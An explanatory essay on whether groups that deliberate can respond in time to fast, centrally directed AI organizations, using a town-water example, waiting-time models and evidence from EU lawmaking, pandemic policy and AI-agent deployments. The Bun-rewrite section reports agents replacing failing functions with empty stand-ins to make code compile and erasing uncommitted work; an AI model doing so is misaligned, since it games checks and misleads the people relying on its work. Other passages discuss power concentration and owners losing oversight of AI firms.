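# Decision speed: can populations that deliberate keep up with centrally directed AI organizations?

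## What is the worry about decision speed?

Organizations differ greatly in how long they take to decide. A shopkeeper can change a price before opening time, a company board may meet once a month, and a national electorate votes every few years. Artificial intelligence could widen these differences. AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, already write software and answer customers. An organization that also handed them most of its management might spot an opportunity, choose a plan and act within minutes. A town, trade union or country that consults its members first needs days at best and often years. The worry is that the faster side will win a dispute simply because it is faster, even if the other side has more people, more resources or a better claim.

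In a *centrally directed AI organization*, AI systems do the work, including most of the management, and follow one person, one small group or one controlling system. A *deliberating population* is any group that must consult, vote or agree before it acts as one, from the partners of a law firm to an electorate. Central direction matters as much as the AI does, because AI agents that answer to twelve partners, each with a veto, have to wait for the partners to decide.

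Suppose the owner of the wells and treatment works that supply a small town decides to sell. The town wants to buy them, and so does an investment firm with one human owner and a staff of AI agents. The agents read the sale notice the minute it appears, value the wells overnight and have an offer ready by morning for the firm's owner to approve. The town's water manager sees the notice three days later. The council then has to announce a meeting, hear residents and vote on the money. The town might be willing to pay more than the firm, but it will lose the chance to buy if the seller signs with the firm before the council votes.

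MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe larger moves of this kind. A company or country at the technological frontier might use land purchases or exclusive rights deals to secure rare earth minerals or sites for power generation before others recognize their value. That would give it a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain from acting first. The losers in this example are late partly because they don't see what is happening, which a quicker vote would not fix.

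### Thinking, executing and deciding

People who call AI "fast" may mean any of three things. *Thinking speed* is how quickly an actor reasons to an answer. *Execution speed* is how quickly it completes one step, such as drafting an offer or writing a program. *Decision tempo* is how often it completes a full cycle of noticing, deciding and acting. AI directly raises thinking and execution speed, but it raises tempo much less if the slow part of the cycle is something else.

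In a hypothetical case, a software feature takes ten days to write and twenty to review and approve. If an AI agent writes it in one day, writing becomes ten times faster, but the whole cycle only shrinks from 30 days to 21.

Software teams already have this problem. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay on software development, points out that writing code used to be slower than reviewing it, so nobody felt a need to program more slowly. As an example of the backlog that builds up when code becomes easy to write, it cites OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent project with more than 2,500 pull requests (proposed code changes that someone has to review). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracked the same group of developers over 28 months. Most worked without AI at first, but their employer then made it compulsory, and by the end AI tools were writing most of their code. The paper's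 survey of earlier research also gives some reason for caution about execution speed, because most studies of coding tools measure only throughput and their results disagree.

One person can finish a review alone, but agreement requires several people and is harder to speed up. *The Consensus Bottleneck*, an essay from Fradkin and Benzell's economics and technology newsletter, argues that employees of large organizations spend so much time in meetings because that is where people with a stake in the outcome gather the context, exercise judgment and decide what to do next. Even if AI wrote every line of a company's software, people would still meet to decide what the software should do.

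The essay gives two reasons why AI will not soon remove those meetings. First, firms exist to serve human owners and, less directly, human customers, so someone has to ask these people what they want until AI can predict it very accurately. Second, firms are political structures full of veto players, people who can each block a decision. Launching a product, or even swapping the AI model behind one feature, involves many of them, so code that a team could write and ship in a day may take months to deploy. The essay grants that this consultation may produce better decisions.

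The essay forecasts that large firms will mostly fail to break the habit, and that new firms designed to need as little human agreement as possible will take over many of their functions. These firms might let single managers decide alone, replace employees with agents, or send AI delegates (agents that act, vote or negotiate in one person's name) to meetings in managers' place. They would outmaneuver larger rivals through speed. The essay credits this reasoning to John Boyd, the American military theorist whose OODA loop describes a decision cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

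This argument rests on incentives, and the essay offers no data on whether such firms win. The essay also limits its own forecast, because if a human still has to say what the owners want, the new firm's speed depends on how often its agents need to ask. If an owner approves every offer personally, the firm can't make offers for the third of the day when the owner is asleep.

Business writers are less guarded. Cheek, in *'No One Works Here' urges firms to replace human bottlenecks with AI*, calls the need to schedule a meeting or build consensus a bottleneck and possibly a threat to a company's survival. In his account, information in an established firm travels up the hierarchy through rounds of summary and debate, and the market has moved by the time a decision comes back down. Cheek teaches at the MIT Sloan School of Management and co-founded an institute that promotes AI-driven enterprises,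 so he has a stake in the argument. But he acknowledges that firms often get slower when they first deploy an agent, because checking its output takes longer than doing the work would have. He also limits his argument to matters such as pricing, supply routes and customer queries, where a wrong decision is usually easy to correct, so it does not cover decisions such as control of a town's water.

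### People awake for one hour and forty minutes a day

The same mismatch can arise between a whole society and the technology around it. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this *asymmetric acceleration*. If every historical process sped up equally, they reason, history would take the same course, only sooner. But technological progress speeds up some processes more than others. People still need time to learn, think and talk to one another, and many institutions run on fixed schedules, so speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing people down.

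In one thought experiment, the century from 1925 to 2025 has all its actual technological change, but everyone is awake for only 100 minutes a day, a tenth of a waking day of 16 hours and 40 minutes. People would have to absorb the same inventions and crises with a tenth of the time to understand them.

In a companion version, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis running ten times faster. The crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have led to a quite different and riskier course. A group can match a faster opponent by deciding before it has thought the matter through, but it may then make a worse decision.

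Their example of a fixed schedule comes from the FDA, the American drug regulator. The agency held a key meeting on emergency authorization of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason, they suggest, is a rule requiring it to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead, a wait that faster thinking inside the agency would not have shortened.

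The argument depends on the large assumption that AI will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. Their thought experiment shows what that would feel like but is not evidence that it will happen. They do not claim that the faster world would be worse overall. They think AI advisers could help decision-makers a good deal, but they still expect human brains and institutional calendars to limit how fast decisions are made. Asymmetric acceleration becomes a contest between two sides when a rival's decisions keep pace with the technology while the population's still follow institutional calendars, though MacAskill and Moorhouse do not describe it as a contest.

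### The worry at full strength

A centrally directed AI organization thinks and acts faster than a population that deliberates, and it has nobody to persuade. It completes a move before the population has agreed on a response, then uses what it gained to make the next one. The population can keep its procedures and respond too late every time, or it can drop them, hand its decisions to a few people with AI systems, and come to resemble its opponent. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) applies the concern about speed to states, arguing that AI actors will probably operate much faster than regulators can respond and that countries that rely on human decision cycles could struggle to compete.

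The worry is also political. Until now, large undertakings have required many people, and people can refuse. According to *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million. A small group with an AI workforce would not have to convince that many people that its plans were acceptable. This would save time, but it would also remove a check on what leaders can attempt. The analysis also raises the possibility that progress becomes so rapid that elections, held years apart, no longer have much influence.

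One popular remedy is to spread AI tools widely. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* argues that sharing capabilities creates checks and balances that make it harder for any one group to seize power, although distributing powerful systems widely carries its own risks. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise want access to frontier AI to remain open to many parties, within and across countries. This remedy addresses a gap in capability but does less about a gap in speed, because a side that must first agree on how to use its tools will be slower than an equally equipped side that doesn't.

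If the town had the same AI models as the firm, its agents would find the sale notice within a minute and value the wells by morning, but they would then have to wait for the council. AI tools may shorten the wait somewhat. A reader replying to *The Consensus Bottleneck* observes that many meetings serve mainly to share context, which AI assistants could pass among themselves. Residents who want different things from their water supply would still have to settle their disagreement.

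### The response-time test

None of this establishes that the slower side loses. For that it has to be too slow for the particular move it faces, which depends on two durations. *Response time* is the time a group needs to notice a move, decide on an answer and carry it out. *Lock-in time* is the time from the start of the move until others can no longer undo it at a bearable cost. A group can still stop a move if

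notice time + decision time + action time < lock-in time.

The arithmetic in this test is this reference's own, but the test's three parts are familiar from management writing. *Decision-Making by Consensus Doesn't Work in the AI Era* (Rosenthal and Zuckerman, 2026) ties a company's success to how fast it identifies signals, makes decisions and executes them.

Suppose the town needs 3 days to notice the firm's offer, 14 to decide and 5 to submit a rival bid, for a total response time of 22 days. If the sale takes 30 days to become final, the town has 8 days to spare. The firm could make a decision every hour, or 528 in those 22 days, and the town could still stop the sale. Deciding every minute would not help the firm either, unless the extra decisions made the sale final sooner.

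Perhaps most of the 30 days went on inspections, contracts and filings, and AI agents could complete the whole process in 3. The town would then be 19 days late. Even if the council decided instantly, the town would still be late, because noticing and acting together take 8 days.

| Lock-in time | Result with a response time of 22 days | Decision time that would still be short enough |
|---|---|---|
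| 30 days | In time by 8 days | Under 22 days |
| 20 days | Late by 2 days | Under 12 days |
| 10 days | Late by 12 days | Under 2 days |
| 3 days | Late by 19 days | None |

The test also gives a fairer measure of what shared tools can do. If AI cuts the town's notice time to almost nothing and its action time to one day, while the council still takes 14 days, response time falls from 22 days to about 15. The town is still far slower than the firm, but it can now stop a sale that locks in after 20 days. It still can't stop one that locks in after 10.

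Real cases will not have such clean numbers. Noticing a move includes becoming sure enough of it to act, which can take longer than any other step. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Those that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data leave society exposed to harm. Lock-in also seldom happens at a single moment. A court might undo the water sale a year later, though a small town, unlike a rich city, could not afford the price.

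A late response is not always fatal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly compares the time between consequential changes in deployed AI with the time needed to assess them and respond adequately. It adds that existing safeguards may be adequate even when the changes come faster than the responses, because restrictions may already cover the new behavior or developers may hold a change back until controls are ready. The town would have such a safeguard if its charter already barred any sale of the wells without a public vote. This is a *standing rule*, a decision that a group makes in advance and that takes effect when a stated condition holds, without new deliberation.

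The test covers single moves. Suppose the firm makes two on the same day, each with a lock-in time of 30 days, and the council can consider only one matter at a time. The town answers one move on day 22. It deliberates on the other from day 17 to day 31 and needs 5 more days to act, so its answer comes on day 36, six days late, although it would have been in time for either move alone. A rival could also abandon the wells on day 10 and buy the land upstream instead, so that the council votes on an offer that no longer exists. Tempo can therefore matter against an opponent that keeps changing its move, even when each lock-in time is long.

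## Why do groups that consult take so long, and what does the time buy?

The council in the water example needs 14 days to decide whether to bid for the wells, but its members meet for only a few hours of that time. They spend the rest waiting for a meeting date, for replies, or for someone else to finish a step.

Most collective decisions go through the same seven steps. Someone notices a matter that needs a decision, and someone with the authority puts it on the agenda. The group gathers views, discusses them and votes. A second body or an official may have to ratify the result, and then somebody carries it out.

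Suppose the town clerk takes 2 days to draft a motion and put it on the agenda, and the law then requires 7 days of public notice. The hearing takes a day, councillors spend 2 days amending the motion, and they vote the next day. The mayor signs it a day later, so the whole process takes 14 days.

Some of the work can overlap. During the week of notice, residents can send in comments while an engineer spends four days valuing the wells. Other steps must happen in order. Councillors, for example, can't vote on a motion before they settle its wording. The total time is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, which project planners call the critical path. If an AI system values the wells in an hour instead of four days, the town saves no time, because the notice period still lasts a week. Cutting the notice period to two days would save five days with the AI system, but only three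 with the engineer, because the town would still have to wait four days for the valuation.

Group size slows discussion most when people take turns speaking. If each of 100 people speaks for five minutes, one round lasts 8 hours and 20 minutes. With 10,000 people, it would last almost 35 days without a break. People can vote or write comments at the same time, so a larger group slows those steps much less.

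### Waiting for replies

A simple model shows how much less. Suppose N people each have to answer a message, such as a ballot, and do so independently of one another. Their delays are random, with a mean of m, and follow an exponential distribution. This means that a person who has kept the group waiting for a week is no more likely to answer in the next hour than one who received the message a minute ago. The expected wait for the first k replies is

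m(H_N − H_(N−k)), where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n and H_0 = 0.

The average wait for each reply depends on how many people have yet to answer. Any of the N people can supply the first answer, so it arrives after m/N on average. The second takes another m/(N−1), and the last takes another m because only one person remains. Adding the first k of these waits gives the formula.

With a mean delay of 2 days, the expected waits are:

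| Group size | More than half | Two thirds | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.5 days | 2.0 days | 5.7 days |
| 100 | 1.4 days | 2.2 days | 10.4 days |
| 10,000 | 1.4 days | 2.2 days | 19.6 days |

A majority of 10,000 people replies as quickly as a majority of 100, and sooner than one named official, who takes 2 days on average. Unanimity is slow because it requires waiting for the slowest people to reply. In a group of 100, the last ten account for more than half of the wait.

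Each round of consultation adds another wait. A group of 100 that needs a majority to reply to a draft, then to amendments and then to a final text waits 4.2 days in total. If everyone must reply each time, it waits 31 days. The decision rule and the number of rounds therefore matter much more than the size of the group.

The most important assumption is that everyone eventually replies. If 5 people in 100 never do, the wait for 51 replies rises only from 1.4 days to 1.5, but the wait for all 100 never ends. This is why many groups set a deadline or count silence as consent. Real delays are also not independent, since half the members may be on holiday in the same week. Opposition also lengthens the wait. If 60 of the 100 support a motion, the 51st yes arrives after 3.7 days on average, and if only 51 support it, the average wait is 9 days. A majority vote on a divisive question can therefore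 be nearly as slow as unanimity, unless the group closes the ballot on a fixed date.

Someone must also combine the replies, which takes time. The economist Roy Radner studied this delay in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993). In a simple version of his model, managers have to merge 40 reports into one figure, and each manager can add one report per hour. A manager working alone needs 40 hours. Eight managers need 8 hours, 5 to add up five reports each and 3 to merge their subtotals in pairs. Twenty managers still need 7 hours, because more subtotals require more rounds of merging. Extra staff can't remove this delay, though faster staff can shorten each step. Radner's managers all want the same thing, so his model leaves out the time people spend disagreeing.

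### How many people should have to agree?

Because unanimity is slow, a group might prefer to let one person decide. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treated the choice of decision rule as a trade-off between two costs. *External costs* are the harms a person suffers from other people's decisions. They fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and reach zero under unanimity because anyone can refuse. *Decision costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the number of people required, and steeply near unanimity, because each remaining person can hold out for a better deal. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two, and Buchanan and Tullock saw no reason why it should always be a simple majority. They expected people to want a stricter rule for decisions that could do them severe harm.

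We can use the waiting times above as a proxy for decision costs. Suppose a town has 100 voters, and harmful decisions are expected to cost each voter $100 under majority rule, $50 under a two-thirds rule and nothing under unanimity. These figures are invented, as are the two prices for a day's delay.

| Rule | Wait | Total cost per voter if a day costs $10 | Total if a day costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
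| Majority | 1.4 days | $114 | $240 |
| Two thirds | 2.2 days | $72 | $270 |
| Everyone | 10.4 days | $104 | $1,040 |

The two-thirds rule is best when delay does little harm, and majority rule is best when it does a lot. A fast rival makes delay more harmful, so voters have a reason to accept a rule that protects each of them less, even if the rival never defeats them.

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that policies become harder to change as veto players, the people or bodies able to block a change, grow in number and diverge in their aims. But an extra veto player doesn't always matter. Suppose the monthly water charge is $40. The council wants $60, a residents' board wants $50 and the town's bank wants $55, and each prefers whatever is closest to its own figure. The council would accept anything from $40 to $80, the board anything up to $60 and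 the bank anything up to $70. They can agree on any charge between $40 and $60, and removing the bank's veto would not widen that range. But if an ombudsman who wants $30 gains a veto, no change is possible, even if everyone replies immediately.

A group like this struggles to respond to a rival's move, but it is hard to push into a change that needs its consent, such as selling wells under a charter that requires a public vote.

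### How long have public decisions taken?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, shows how much of a long process is waiting. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and its public consultation closed on 6 August with 304 submissions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Timeline of Developments*. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then worked out their positions in parallel. The Council finished on 6 December 2022 but, as the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence* explains, it could not begin negotiations until Parliament had a position too. Parliament did not have one until 14 June 2023, so negotiations would have started no sooner if the Council had been faster.

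The EU's AI Act entered into force more than seven months after negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) lists votes by government representatives and parliamentary committees in February, the full Parliament's vote on 13 March, and a legal and linguistic check in April. The Council endorsed the text in May. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, the law was signed on 13 June and published on 12 July. It entered into force 20 days later. Some preparation overlapped with these formalities, since the EU set up its AI Office seven weeks before the full Parliament voted.

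The EU AI Act took 1,198 days to go from proposal to entry into force, and none of its requirements applied at that point, as the Future of Life Institute's *Timeline of key dates* (2024) notes. The first rules took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *The EU AI Act timeline*, 1,383 days after the proposal. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act implementation timeline* (2025) allows at least three years from publication for the whole act to take effect. This was ordinary lawmaking, so it is weak evidence of how fast the EU can act in an emergency.

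Citizens' assemblies bring together randomly selected people to study a question and recommend an answer. They typically have 50 to 200 members, according to *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), a paper on AI and democratic deliberation. Ireland's assembly spent five weekends on abortion law between November 2016 and April 2017, and the country held its referendum in May 2018. These meetings took up about ten days of those eighteen months. The rest included the gaps between weekends, a parliamentary committee's review and the referendum campaign.

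The coronavirus pandemic let researchers compare many governments facing the same threat at almost the same time. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) covers 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 15 January to 30 March 2020. It records when each country adopted each of five nationwide measures, including school closures and limits on movement, counting from the country's first confirmed case.

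Their statistical model estimates how much each factor changes a country's chance of adopting a measure on a given day, provided it hasn't already done so. The result is a hazard ratio, where a number below 1 means slower adoption. For each extra point on a 100-point index of electoral democracy, the ratio was 0.939, so the daily chance was about 6 percent lower. Compounding this over nine points, the standard deviation among these countries, gives a daily chance 43 percent lower. The estimate is imprecise, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the nine-point difference runs from 1 percent lower to 68 percent lower.

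Neighbors had a clearer effect. Each earlier adoption in the same region raised a country's daily chance of following by 32 percent, and stronger democracies were more sensitive to such examples. Copying can shorten deliberation, because a government that sees its neighbors close their schools has less to work out for itself. But a country that copies may lock down too early or too late for its own situation, as Sebhatu and colleagues point out.

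The study is limited evidence about deliberating populations because governments made these decisions, usually without waiting for a public consultation. A delay may therefore reflect a minister's fear of voters rather than time spent consulting them. The study also leaves out regional measures, and it can't show whether the faster countries made better decisions.

Cronert (2022), in *Precaution and proportionality in pandemic politics*, found the opposite pattern for school closures in 170 countries. One extra point on a ten-point democracy scale was associated with a 35 percent higher daily chance of closing schools. His sample included many autocracies, and he counted regional closures and closures before a country's first case. He argues that elected leaders hurry because they fear blame for doing too little, while a capable civil service lets a country wait. El Salvador announced its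 closure before it had a confirmed case. Singapore, which has a low democracy score and a very capable administration, waited 75 days after its first case while it traced and isolated infected people.

Other studies don't settle the dispute. Redlin (2022), in *Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19*, found that democracy slowed lockdown measures across 173 countries over a longer period, to October 2021. In *Timing of non-pharmaceutical interventions to mitigate COVID-19 transmission*, less democratic countries also acted earlier on average. In the same analysis, governments closed schools nationwide an average of 13 days after a first case and imposed national lockdowns after an average of 21, excluding countries that took longer than a cutoff of 30 or 45 days. Whatever effect democracy had, many governments that take years to pass ordinary laws acted within weeks, partly by using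 emergency powers.

### What does the time buy?

Some of the time lets groups learn more before they decide. Singapore's wait let it see whether tracing and isolation would be enough before it sent every child home. The EU's AI Act also benefited from passing slowly. The Commission's original proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, while lawmakers were still working on the act, and the final version also regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A law passed in six months would have needed an early amendment. The longer process still did not get everything right, and the EU has since changed the act through a package called the AI Omnibus, in force since July 2026.

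A group can also correct its members' errors. If each person independently has a 60 percent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, a majority of nine is right 73 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. This takes little time because it needs only one round of voting. Voting doesn't correct errors if people tend to be wrong, or if they all rely on the same mistaken source. Discussion can expose a shared mistake or spread it.

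Winning consent takes time, and consent matters most when a decision depends on cooperation. Lockdowns work only if people comply, and Sebhatu and colleagues note that people's willingness to comply tends to fade. According to research that Enríquez and colleagues review, people are more willing to accept a decision they dislike if they think the process was fair and included them. A leader who skips consultation may therefore decide sooner but lose the time saved enforcing the decision.

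Deliberation also gives people more chance to change their minds than a quick poll does. In the studies that Enríquez and colleagues cite, participants in organized deliberation learned facts about the issue, moved toward more moderate positions and recognized concerns they had not considered. Hostility between political camps fell, and the effect lasted. Supporters of deliberation see this change in what people want as the main reason to talk before voting.

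### Can deliberation go faster?

Enríquez and colleagues call deliberation "inherently slow" because people need time to understand other perspectives, update their beliefs and reach a reasoned accommodation. They argue that this process "cannot be compressed" without losing the change in preferences that gives deliberation its democratic value. In their view, AI should therefore make information easier to access but leave the deliberation to people.

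The only citation for this claim is Fishkin and colleagues' *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021). The study compares about 500 American voters who discussed national policy over one long weekend in 2019, at an event called America in One Room, with a control group that did not deliberate. This is evidence that deliberation changes minds, but it can't show that a shorter event would have changed them less. And if a weekend is enough, the unavoidable part of deliberation takes days, while public decisions often take months or years.

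Other work that Enríquez and colleagues describe suggests that some of the benefits can come quickly. In one experiment, an AI system asked people to explain the arguments for their own position, without offering any of its own, and their views became less extreme. In another, people who learned what others actually believed moved closer to agreement across party lines. AI systems can also summarize thousands of comments, which would otherwise take teams of trained facilitators. These results weaken the claim that no part of the reasoning itself can go faster, though they don't show that a group can complete a whole deliberation in an afternoon.

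Human attention sets a firmer limit on speed. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI mediator speeds up the mediation, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Shortcuts can also damage the result. Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that AI summaries underrepresent minority views, so a group that reads only the summary may agree sooner because it never heard the objection. A direct test of what extra time adds would give randomly chosen groups the same question and materials, let some deliberate for a day and others for several weeks, and then compare what they learned, how far they changed their minds and whether they accepted the outcome.

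The claim about deliberation therefore justifies less of the town's delay than it first seems to. Suppose AI tools draft the motion at once, the law requires 2 days of notice instead of 7, the council takes 3 days for the hearing, amendments and vote, and the mayor signs the same evening. The decision then takes 5 days instead of 14. If the town also notices the sale immediately and needs a day to bid, its response time is 6 days. It could stop a sale that locks in after 10 days, but not one that locks in after 3.

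Cutting the notice from seven days to two would leave residents as much time to argue at the hearing, but fewer of them might attend. Enríquez and colleagues observe that public hearings already favor people with time and confidence. A nurse on night shifts, for example, would find it harder to rearrange her week with only two days' notice.

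## How fast can an AI-staffed organization decide and act?

With its shortened procedure, the town can answer the investment firm's bid for its wells in 6 days. Whether that is soon enough depends on how fast the firm can complete the purchase, which depends on how much of an organization's work AI can speed up. The evidence consists of speculation about companies with no human staff and figures from software and AI companies that have handed part of their work to agents.

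### A company run by copies of one manager

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems that can do basically anything a human can. He argues that people who expect such systems focus too much on how clever each one will be and too little on what a group of them could do because they are software.

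Today, a company that wants another excellent engineer has to find, hire and train one. Patel's firm would copy an engineer it already has, including the judgment and unwritten knowledge that take a person years to develop. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and give each copy a different project.

Copying managers would speed up decisions the most. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees, so he relies on filtered reports and about 30,000 middle managers. Patel imagines replacing all these managers with copies of one AI chief executive. The copies would set the strategy for every product, review every code change and handle every negotiation. They wouldn't have to persuade one another, because they would share the same goals.

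The copies would soon know different things, since each would deal with different customers and problems. In Patel's firm, a central system he calls "mega-Sundar" would send out specialized copies and absorb what they learned. The copies could send back written summaries or the numerical representations that models use internally, or the firm could edit the central system's weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. The central system would then make decisions using the whole firm's knowledge. Patel thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for this one role, and he imagines the system comparing 1,000 strategies in five minutes.

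Such a firm would skip most of the seven steps of a collective decision, because it would not need to gather views, hold a vote or have the result ratified.

Roy Radner's model of managers merging reports gives a rough idea of how much time an organization could save by copying an AI manager. Suppose the manager can read one report per second and 30,000 agents each send it one. A single manager needs 8 hours and 20 minutes to read them all. A thousand copies working in parallel need about 40 seconds. Each copy spends 30 seconds reading 30 reports, and the copies then take about 10 seconds to merge their summaries in pairs until one remains. The reading speed is invented, and the calculation assumes that the summaries omit nothing important.

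Patel is only 25 percent confident that this roughly describes how such firms will work, and the essay offers no measurements. He also argues that the firm would still need the market to test its plans. Profits and losses provide that test, but they arrive more slowly than the firm can change its plans, and a large firm that ignores them may drift away from what customers want.

Patel also worries that shareholders would still know "roughly nothing" about the business while its managers would know everything about it. A shareholder who wanted to understand a decision before approving it would have to delay the firm while she learned. If she approved without understanding, the firm would keep its speed but she would have little control over it.

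### How much work do agents lead today?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already runs copies of AI agents on a large scale. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. Anthropic rates its AI research and development on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, where the company describes the AI as "leading", Claude completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 percent of the work at that level in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

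Anthropic also analyzed more than a billion decisions that its research and engineering agents made in August. If the 30,000 agents on the main platform made all of them, each agent averaged one decision about every 80 seconds, day and night. These decisions were individual steps in a task, such as running a program, so they are evidence of high execution speed but not of high decision tempo.

The 26 percent figure is rough. Anthropic estimated it from Slack messages and other internal records, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI work carries risks.

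OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar figures. In mid-August, the company's research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. Over the previous six months, however, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents produced, and people still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

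Waiting for a person can take up most of the time an AI agent needs to finish a task. Suppose an agent can do a day's work in 30 minutes but must wait two hours for a researcher to answer a question. The task then takes two and a half hours. An agent ten times faster would still take 2 hours and 3 minutes.

Agents can shorten other waits, though. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took these problems to coding agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This is a small, anecdotal example of the change Patel expects, in which people ask software that can answer at once instead of waiting until a colleague is free.

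These companies have commercial reasons to report fast progress, and outsiders can rarely check their claims. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases.

Anthropic let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, review internal data and interview staff for a report published on 5 November 2026. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration,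 but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't judge that conclusion.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the findings but said it was hard to state exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He said METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

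A company with tens of thousands of agents is therefore progressing about twice as fast as before, or perhaps only 1.3 times as fast. This is a large change for a research organization, but far short of doing a month's work in a minute. These figures also measure technical progress, which may have little to do with how fast Anthropic's leaders make decisions.

### A year of programming in eleven days

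Single projects can go much faster. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated the 535,496 lines of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work began on 3 May 2026, and Sumner, Bun's creator, merged the result into the main version on 14 May. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which would make the agents about 33 times faster. Sumner is not a neutral judge, because he used an unreleased Anthropic model and works for Anthropic, which bought the company behind Bun in December 2025.

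Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns in the code. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide for the other agents, a simple version of the knowledge sharing that Patel imagines. After a trial on three files, Sumner ran the agents on all 1,448. Writing the code took about two days and fixing compilation errors took about 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Most of the remaining time was spent getting the code to pass Bun's tests on six combinations of operating system and processor.

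The merged code reached users later, on 17 June, when Anthropic released the first version of its programming tool, Claude Code, to include the new Bun. This was 45 days after the work began. The programmer Willison (2026) confirmed the change by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed tool. Bun's own next official version was still in public testing on 8 July. Meanwhile, Bun's team completed 11 rounds of AI security review and fixed 19 known faults that the translation had introduced.

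If a human translation had also needed 34 days between merging and first release, the whole process would have taken 399 days without agents. It took 45 days with them, so it became about 9 times faster, not 33. Sumner also says his team would never have spent a year on the translation, because they could not have fixed other bugs or added features in the meantime. Fast agents can let an organization take on projects that a slower one would not attempt.

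The project suited AI agents unusually well. Bun already had tests with more than a million checks, which worked whatever language the program was written in, so an agent could find out within minutes whether a change was wrong. A firm buying a town's wells has no such test and may not learn for years whether it paid too much. There is also less evidence from outside software. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which software engineering made up nearly half of agents' actions through the company's public interface.

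### What does coordination cost?

Even copies of one model can disrupt each other's work. About two minutes after Sumner started the full translation, one agent temporarily removed unfinished changes from the shared code, another put them back, and then an agent erased uncommitted work. Sumner banned the commands responsible. The work was still too slow, so he divided the agents among four separate copies of the code, 16 to each.

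When the agents were fixing compiler errors, they worked in groups of four. One wrote a correction, two looked for faults in it, and the fourth applied the reviewers' suggestions. Only 16 of the 64 agents wrote corrections, while the other 48 reviewed or revised them. The agents also misunderstood some instructions. When Sumner told them to get the program to compile, they replaced functions that didn't work with empty stand-ins. He had to change the reviewers' instructions, and the problem took a few hours to fix.

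This is one engineer's account, with no comparison group. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team across 180 configurations. The study used models from three developers and controlled for tools, instructions and computing budgets. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator performed about 81 percent better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the previous one, every kind of team performed 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent.

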